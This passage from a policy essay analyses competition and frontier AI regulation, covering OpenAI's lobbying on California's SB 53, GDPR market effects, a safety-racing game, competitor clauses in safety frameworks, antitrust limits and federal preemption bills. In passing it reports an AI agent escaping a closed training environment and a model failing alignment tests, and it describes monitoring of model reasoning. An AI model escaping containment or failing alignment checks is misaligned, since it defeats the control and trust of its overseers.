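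But Anthropic supported the bill, and the legislature passed it over opposition from other companies. Even companies that negotiate together can want different things. In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, which requires chatbot companies to protect children and vulnerable users. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the talks, and that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. There is some logic to that exemption, but a start-up with an equally good reason for one may not have been part of the talks.

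### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It called for monitoring of models during training and testing, and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

A year earlier, OpenAI had wanted less state regulation. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's Code of Practice, both of which OpenAI had done. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security". According to Forlini, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens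 of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political group that opposed state AI laws.

Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new request could give OpenAI a regulatory "moat". OpenAI had already built the monitoring it wanted the law to require, so the rule would cost it little extra, while a competitor would have to hire staff and buy technology. Kimura's criticism is more credible because his company, which specialises in systems for controlling AI, might gain customers from such a rule. OpenAI's 2025 letter also supports his point: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

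The $500 million revenue exemption would spare start-ups the cost of the new duty unless the duty applied to every frontier developer or legislators later lowered the threshold. Otherwise the cost would fall on Google, Meta and Anthropic, which can afford it, and would weigh most heavily on a company just above the threshold, like the one in the example with $600 million in revenue.

OpenAI says it wants rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Lehane argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because those laboratories now largely set their own rules. He says the company changed its mind on some state bills because of the recent jump in what models can do. The request would also have applied to the kind of incident that had embarrassed OpenAI a month before.

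A company that pays for safeguards has a legitimate reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. The Office of Senator Wiener made this argument for SB 53, saying the bill would turn voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. But the same rule can level the field and raise rivals' costs. The difference is whether the rule improves safety enough to justify what rivals pay, and a company's motives don't determine that.

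Several kinds of evidence would still help to separate the two explanations:

- **The text OpenAI proposes.** A duty limited to large developers fits its stated aim. One that reaches every frontier developer fits Kimura's account better.
- **Rules that would hurt OpenAI most.** After its run of incidents, restoring the $10 million penalty would probably threaten OpenAI more than its rivals. Support for that would be hard to explain as an attack on competitors.
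- **Private lobbying.** Draft amendments, meeting notes and donations would show whether the company asks for the same things in private as in public.
- **Persistence.** The request came in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Lobbying for them through a full session would take more effort than a post on LinkedIn.
- **Costs at other firms.** If smaller developers can buy adequate monitoring cheaply, the rule makes a poor moat.

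OpenAI's later conduct points somewhat in its favour. On 9 September it endorsed four more California bills, including one that would require AI auditors to be independent and transparent. It also said it had begun monitoring everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, without waiting for an amendment. A sincere company would build the safeguards first, but doing so also makes the rule cheap for OpenAI. Kimura himself accepts that the protections may be needed and may also favour OpenAI. Whatever OpenAI intended, legislators can reduce its advantage by keeping the revenue threshold and subsidising shared monitoring tools.

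### What European data-protection law did to competition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data. It offers evidence of how a demanding technology law can affect a market.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using software that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site's pages contacted. This revealed business relationships that are normally hidden.

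One week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. In advertising, the use of suppliers fell by 24 per cent and concentration rose by 25 per cent. By the end of 2018, both overall measures had returned to their earlier levels. Only advertising, which regulators watched most closely, still had 6 per cent fewer supplier relationships and 6 per cent higher concentration than before the law.

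The rebound is hard to interpret. The use of suppliers had been growing for years, so some of the rebound may have happened anyway. The researchers had no group of clearly unaffected websites for comparison, since the law also applies to foreign sites with European users. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have become less cautious when they noticed. The researchers trust their short-run figures more, because three-quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline. They didn't observe prices, so they can't say whether the remaining suppliers charged more.

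*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger effects among phone apps. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47 per cent. Many of the missing apps would probably have been useless, but the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much.

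In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage. Janßen and colleagues also built a model of the market, in which the lower rate of entry eventually reduces the benefit to consumers by 32 per cent. They don't put a value on the privacy that users gained. Like Johnson and colleagues, they struggled to find unaffected products for comparison, so other changes in the app market could account for part of the fall.

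Critics of AI regulation can reasonably cite both studies as a warning, but the frontier laws differ from the GDPR in relevant ways. The GDPR applied to one-person app developers, whereas the heavier American duties apply to a few large companies. An app may cost a few thousand dollars to make, so a few thousand more in legal fees can double its cost. Even $10 million is small next to the investment in a frontier model. The GDPR also reduced revenue, because many apps and websites earned money from the data it restricted. Safety frameworks and audits don't reduce AI developers' revenue in a comparable way, although a delayed release might.

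The EU's basic duties on documentation and copyright resemble the GDPR more closely, since they apply to developers far below the frontier. A market with fewer firms could also be more fragile, because customers would notice the loss of one of ten frontier developers more than the loss of any single app.

Small firms could face compliance costs even under a law that exempts them, if their customers insist on compliance. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose whether or not websites asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites themselves chose the large suppliers, perhaps because they thought these suppliers offered better products or less legal risk. A hospital buying an AI model could likewise insist on a developer with a published framework and an audit. A start-up exempt from both requirements might then have to pay for them anyway or lose the sale.

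## Rivals under weaker rules and the incentive to cut safety work

Developers find an expensive rule easier to bear when their competitors have to follow it too. If a law covers only some of them, careful firms may lose customers and investors to careless ones, and AI may not become much safer.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build their next model carefully or hastily, without knowing what the other will do. In this invented example, the first number in each pair is A's profit and the second is B's.

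| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A hasty | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. If B is careful, A earns 8 by being hasty and 6 by being careful. If B is hasty, A earns 3 by being hasty and 1 by being careful. A therefore earns 2 more by being hasty whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both firms rush and earn 3 each, although they would earn 6 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

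Now suppose a hasty firm faces an expected penalty of *P*. Care is A's best choice whatever B does when

8 − *P* < 6 and 3 − *P* < 1

Both conditions require *P* to be above 2. If both firms face an expected penalty of 2.5, both are careful, each earns 6 and neither pays a penalty. They do better under this law than without it, so a developer that asks for regulation may be sincere.

If the penalty applies only to A, B goes back to haste because it still earns 2 more that way, whatever A does. A would then earn 1 from care and 0.5 from haste (3 minus the penalty of 2.5), so it chooses care. B earns 8, while A earns 1 instead of the 3 it would have earned without any law. One firm is now careful instead of none, but the risk to the public may hardly have fallen, because A's customers may be moving to B's model.

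### What the game leaves out

The payoffs ignore accidents, which could hurt both firms and everybody else. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build the first very powerful AI in which a disaster is possible. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how much precaution to take, from none to complete. Precautions slow a team down, but the fewer the winner takes, the more likely a disaster is.

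The danger grows when skimping on safety helps a team more than skill does, and when the teams strongly want to keep each other from winning. Adding teams can also increase it. More surprisingly, it grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's abilities. A team that knows it is far ahead can take precautions and still expect to win, but teams that know they are level have a strong reason to drop them. This suggests that laws requiring developers to publish test results could increase the danger. But the model leaves out regulators, customers and employees, who could use the same information to demand more care.

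The two firms in the game also choose only once, whereas real developers release models several times a year. Suppose each firm stays careful until the other is hasty, and is hasty ever after. A firm that breaks ranks gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in every later one. If *d* is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round, breaking ranks doesn't pay when

2 < 3*d* / (1 − *d*)

which means when *d* is above 0.4. Firms that care enough about the future could therefore keep each other careful without any law. But each has to be able to see whether the other was careful, and much of the work happens on private computers before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. He considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares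 it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which tie a company's own safeguards to what its rivals do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has three such clauses in an appendix.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
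|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and to delay development and release as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can judge it, and to delay as needed until it does |
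| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that AI wouldn't count if it only kept the overall pace steady by offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

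The clauses commit Anthropic to delay when it is far ahead or when every close rival is also careful, but not when a careless rival is close. Suppose Anthropic and a careful competitor both have highly capable models, and a careless third company will have one in three months. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic isn't far enough ahead and one of its close rivals is careless. The second commitment also doesn't apply if Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, because it then lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to wait.

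Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough, and writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. If it goes ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, and justifies this partly by arguing that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway, it must explain the comparison in its next risk report. If that argument is a major part of its reasoning, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

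By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI could use the rewrite to specify what evidence about a rival would count as confirmation.

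In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. Outsiders can't tell which safeguards it might drop, or how careless a rival would have to be before it did so.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, for a reason that closely matches the one-sided penalty in the game. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

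The old promise had a footnoted exception from the start, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

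Before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if it found a careless rival. It now begins with more modest ones and strengthens them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic had committed to protecting future models from theft by hostile states, but that protection is now a recommendation to the industry. The company kept the safeguards it already had in place. Since good evidence about rivals is scarce, the starting point may matter more than the exceptions.

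Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. In their view, Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't make a future model safe enough. It could pause and fall behind; formally keep the promise but use the exception, which would give it a reason to play down the danger; or drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third because it is honest. The old promise also put pressure on the staff who tested the models, as Karnofsky had described.

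Their criticisms are still substantial. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. By pausing, Anthropic would have shown the world that a leading developer was seriously worried, and acknowledging high risk in a report and then justifying a release won't have the same effect. Some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was. Other developers may copy the retreat without the extra reporting. Anthropic could also have made more unilateral promises, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

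The defence is persuasive only if Anthropic would never have paused. A company can break a promise, but the consequences of breaking it might have changed a close decision. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since partly done so. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include outside audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

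### Exceptions in a framework that the law enforces

California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and a company that properly uses an exception in its framework has complied. Suppose a developer promises to filter out requests for help with biological weapons unless a competitor sells a similar model without such filters. A competitor does so in June, and the developer removes its own filters in July. The attorney general would have no obvious case against the developer. In August, a third company with the same clause could cite both companies to justify removing its filters.

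The excuse for removing the filters is that anyone who wants dangerous help can already get it from the competitor. If a regulator then makes the competitor restore its filters, the other two unprotected models are still on sale. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the careless developer slows this loss of safeguards, but the minimum level of protection still depends on the least careful company.

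An exception with conditions gives a prosecutor more possible grounds for a case. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard under such a clause without announcing it, or without confirming what its rival had done, it would have broken its own framework. A false account of the rival's safeguards might also count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. No exception in a framework can excuse a company from duties the statute imposes, such as reporting incidents.

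Anthropic's clauses raise the opposite difficulty, because they contain promises that the state might want to enforce. But these promises are in Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than in the framework it wrote for SB 53, so the attorney general probably couldn't sue the company for failing to delay when it was far ahead. Even if a court treated the policy as binding, the state would have to prove that Anthropic had "clear evidence" of its lead.

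The EU Act is stricter because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk has no exception for developers whose competitors are careless, so a developer couldn't defend a breach by pointing to its own framework. State legislators could move closer to the EU rule by requiring developers to notify the state before they use a competitor clause, supply their evidence, and restore the safeguard once the rival improves. They could also forbid such clauses for a few safeguards, such as those that stop models from helping with biological weapons.

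### Developers that don't take part

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but the AI Act applies to it as much as to OpenAI. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The AI Office can't make Meta sign, but it can ask the company to show, measure by measure, how its own practices achieve the same protection. If the answers are poor, the Office can evaluate a model. If officials accepted vaguer answers from Meta than from companies that signed, staying out of the Code would become an advantage, and other companies might do the same.

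xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and complained that the copyright rules went too far. Its partial signature is therefore less of a worry for safety than Meta's refusal. The advantage it might gain concerns training data, since a developer that pays less attention to publishers' objections can collect more text. The AI Office can check whether xAI has the copyright policy and documentation that the Act demands anyway.

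Regulators have to act early on open-weight models. The Commission can request tests and safeguards before release. Evaluators should test such a model with its refusals removed, because someone will remove them. After release, officials can take action against companies that sell services based on the model, or ask hosting platforms to remove copies, but they can't reach copies on private computers. A careless open-weight release can also affect other developers' duties by triggering competitor clauses and, under the Code, excusing weaker models from the security commitment.

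The Act also covers a Chinese developer that sells access to a model in Europe, and the developer's EU representative gives the AI Office a point of contact. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, so excluding it from the market is a more realistic threat. Whether that works depends on how much the company sells there. In the game, a hasty firm facing a careful one earns 8. If a fifth of that comes from Europe, exclusion leaves it with 6.4, still more than the 6 it would earn by being careful. Exclusion deters the firm only if it would lose more than a quarter of its profit, which is a good reason for several governments to act together.

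Regulators can block a product more effectively than a model. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered a block on the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but people in Italy could still download the model's weights. US state attorneys general have even less power over foreign developers, because they would have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over the company and then find assets to seize.

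Governments can also try to reduce the threat from foreign rivals directly. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he welcomes a White House plan for a hotline with China to report incidents. Export controls might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work, but they do nothing to make American companies use the time that way.

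### Agreements between rivals to slow down

The obvious way out for two firms stuck at 3 each is to agree that both will be careful, but competition law makes this risky. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU's treaties contain a similar ban. Both are especially strict about deals to fix prices or limit output. Developers can usually share a method for detecting deceptive models or work together on a technical standard, but an agreement to postpone releases or cap the size of training runs looks much more like a limit on output.

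A good motive may not make such an agreement lawful. In the 1970s an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and left that judgment to Congress. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they told a court that public safety required them to stop racing each other.

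There are good reasons for the suspicion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI companies that agreed on a common level of safety could likewise turn it into a ceiling. The game also leaves out customers, who might face higher prices and later products when the firms move from 3 to 6.

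Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't dispute that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and an agreed slowdown suits whichever company is ahead.

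American law already offers narrower protection than a general antitrust exemption. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A 1984 statute limits damages against joint research ventures that register with the government. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. Something like this third option seems most suitable for a slowdown. Officials could attend the talks, publish the terms, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, and end the agreement on a fixed date.

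Congress could also impose the limits itself, so the companies wouldn't need to agree on them. American law lets rivals lobby together for such a statute. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called on frontier developers to accept shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. It suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without checks and penalties, each company would still have the same incentive as in the game. In *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, The Information expects OpenAI to find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

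### When a developer slows down alone

The game predicts that no firm will be careful while its rival is hasty, but OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI did this because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking.

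OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computation it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring.

In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause followed an agent's escape from a closed training environment, and OpenAI said it came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. During the same weeks, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

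These decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay that no regulator has ordered. The developer's losses are harder to judge. If the computation used in frontier training doubles every six months, a complete halt of 25 days, the combined length of the two pauses, would leave a developer about 10 per cent behind the trend. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research and work on products for customers continued in August, so OpenAI's halts weren't complete. But the largest run stayed on hold for longer than two weeks, and the company lost several weeks of Astra sales.

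OpenAI's restraint was partly a response to outside pressure. By late September it had received subpoenas and questions from regulators, and another escape could have harmed it far more than a late product. Its own accidents had raised the expected penalty for haste, so a company that has had no public accident would feel less of this pressure. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed exactly what it stopped, so its rivals couldn't be sure how careful it was being.

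Care can also bring rewards, and an extra profit of more than 2 for a careful firm would change the game as much as a penalty does. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to mention this to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. He adds that a company that races to the front to set an example also makes everyone else race.

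Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI in August and, according to The Next Web, said it had no need to slow down. A month later Amodei argued that the whole industry must slow down, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to give evaluators access.

A company can limit its loss from a pause by making the pause a trial. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan in which a developer stops work on new capabilities, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if nobody else pauses. In the game, a firm that is careful for one round against a hasty rival earns 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. If the rival then joins in for four rounds, the firm gains 3 in each, or 12 in total. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the rival joining in is above one in six.

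Real companies would struggle to make that calculation. Irving himself warns that a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do. Anthropic's competitor clauses depend on the same kind of evidence.

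## State, federal and foreign rules

If a law bound every American developer, companies would not have to guess how careful their domestic rivals are. So far, three states have written most of the American rules. Congress and the White House have argued since 2025 over whether a national law should add to the state rules or replace them.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling replaces state rules on the same subject, including stricter ones. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, New York could still require a report within 24 hours under a floor, but not under a ceiling. California's 15-day deadline would stop mattering in either case, because developers would already have reported the incident.

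A federal statute can specify how much state law it displaces, or "preempts". If it doesn't, courts ask whether a company can obey both laws, whether the state law obstructs what Congress wanted, and whether federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room. If a federal law meant to set minimum standards is badly drafted, a court may therefore read it as barring stricter state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to prevent this in the statute's text. It accepts narrow preemption in exchange for a strong federal framework, provided that victims can still sue under state law.

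The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. It can't build a separate model for Illinois, so the strictest state in effect sets the rules for voters in other states, who didn't elect its legislators. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse four states of trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". A federal agency could also gather scarce specialists in one place and show them classified intelligence, which 50 state attorneys general can't do.

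Even if today's state laws are compatible, later ones may not be. To use invented figures, if each of ten large states has a 5 per cent chance every year of imposing a duty that conflicts with the other states' laws, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 92 per cent (1 − 0.95^50). California's legislators accept some of this reasoning, since SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from adding their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

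The best argument for leaving states free to regulate AI is that Congress may replace their laws with very little. In the summer of 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules in their place, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. States can also try different rules, and others can copy what works. New York tried a shorter reporting deadline and Illinois a compulsory audit, and both ideas have since appeared in a federal bill. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" for this reason, although one state's experiment with rules for a national product also affects people in the other states.

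Perault and Ramaswamy's constitutional objection to state laws that burden the national market became harder to sustain after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The Court left open challenges to laws that discriminate against other states' businesses, but the frontier AI laws don't appear to discriminate in this way.

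### One developer in three states

Take an invented developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue and a model above 10^26 operations, which it sells throughout the United States.

| Duty | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 or 2028 | How to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describe how it "approaches" each topic | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic | Close to California's | Write one framework to New York's standard |
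| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Send reports to all three states within 72 hours |
| Audit | Describe any use of outside assessors | Describe any use of outside assessors | Yearly independent audit | Commission the Illinois audit and describe it in the framework |
| Staff who raise concerns | Anonymous channel and ban on retaliation | No section in the act | Own protections and internal channels | Run one channel for all staff |

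Obeying one of these duties doesn't mean breaking another. Dunne thinks the legislatures coordinated the three laws. The developer still has to deal with several offices, each of which can ask its own questions. If filings and legal advice cost $200,000 a year per state, the developer would pay $600,000 a year for three states and $10 million, or 0.5 per cent of its revenue, for fifty.

Different interpretations of the same words could cause developers more trouble than the paperwork. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, California's attorney general could accept the developer's reading of its own framework and New York's could reject it. The developer would then have to follow the stricter reading everywhere or risk a lawsuit. It is therefore reasonable to predict a "patchwork" of rules, although the complaint is weak when applied to the three laws' main duties today.

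### Orders and bills in Washington

| Measure | Main duties for developers | Enforcer | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Justice Department, by suing states | None directly |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary review of new models | None | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Safety frameworks and outside verification | State attorneys general keep a role | Displaces laws on developing models for three years |
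| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, audits, incident reports | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general; Commerce Department for emergency orders | Displaces state duties on three subjects, with no end date |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care | Federal government, with power to block models | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Federal government, through civil penalties and emergency powers | Sets a floor |

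On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and states with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, except those on child safety and on states' own purchases of AI. A president can't repeal a state statute by order, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

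In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks. In early June Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, mention the order in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), where they argue for binding rules. They published their draft of the Great American AI Act the same week.

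The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have certified private bodies to check compliance. In return, the draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said that California's law on training-data summaries would no longer apply and that the three frontier safety laws would be "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft could preempt all three.

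Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the floor under state AI law into "a federal ceiling". Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it, as written, worse than nothing. Three years is a short time for a statute, but if training compute doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold in that time.

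### What the FRONTIER Act would replace

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking the safety part of their draft and narrowed its preemption, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stronger than SB 53 in several ways. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for company frameworks and would have to review them every year. California has no such minimum requirements. For the largest developers, a licensed outside body would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this arrangement because these bodies can change their methods without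 waiting for Congress.

Unlike California's law, the bill also counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified as loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the term. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that went 100 days without a required framework could owe $100 million.

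Under the bill, states would lose power over three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they handle that risk, and incident reports. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But the bill bans only "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new. A state rule requiring developers to encrypt their model weights might also survive, because it doesn't obviously fall under any of the three subjects. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive too. If the sponsors want a uniform national rule, they will have to write this section more clearly.

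Preemption would also cover more developers than the federal duties do, because it would protect anyone who builds an AI model, while the duties begin at 10^26 operations. If a small developer trained an alarming model below that threshold, the bill wouldn't require it to disclose the risk, and no state could do so under an AI-specific law. A company with $700 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would also be exempt from the federal framework duty, though California requires it to publish a framework.

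The dates leave another gap. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, but the section preempting state law has no delayed start. For up to a year, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules while the federal ones hadn't yet begun. Congress could fix this by starting preemption when each federal duty takes effect.

States would keep their general laws, so Alabama's consumer-protection inquiry into OpenAI and California's nuisance suit could probably continue. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue under the federal act. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop, and could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding resolution. A lenient federal administration could therefore end a stricter state's lawsuit by filing its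 own.

### The Senate draft and the midterm elections

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, the negotiators still hadn't published a text, according to Reuters, as relayed by Stan. Majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were leading the talks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

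Such a duty of care could cover dangers that a list of required documents would miss, but its value depends on who tests the models and how much power the government gets. The negotiators were still arguing about both. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would lapse after at most 45 days. Later orders would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new evidence.

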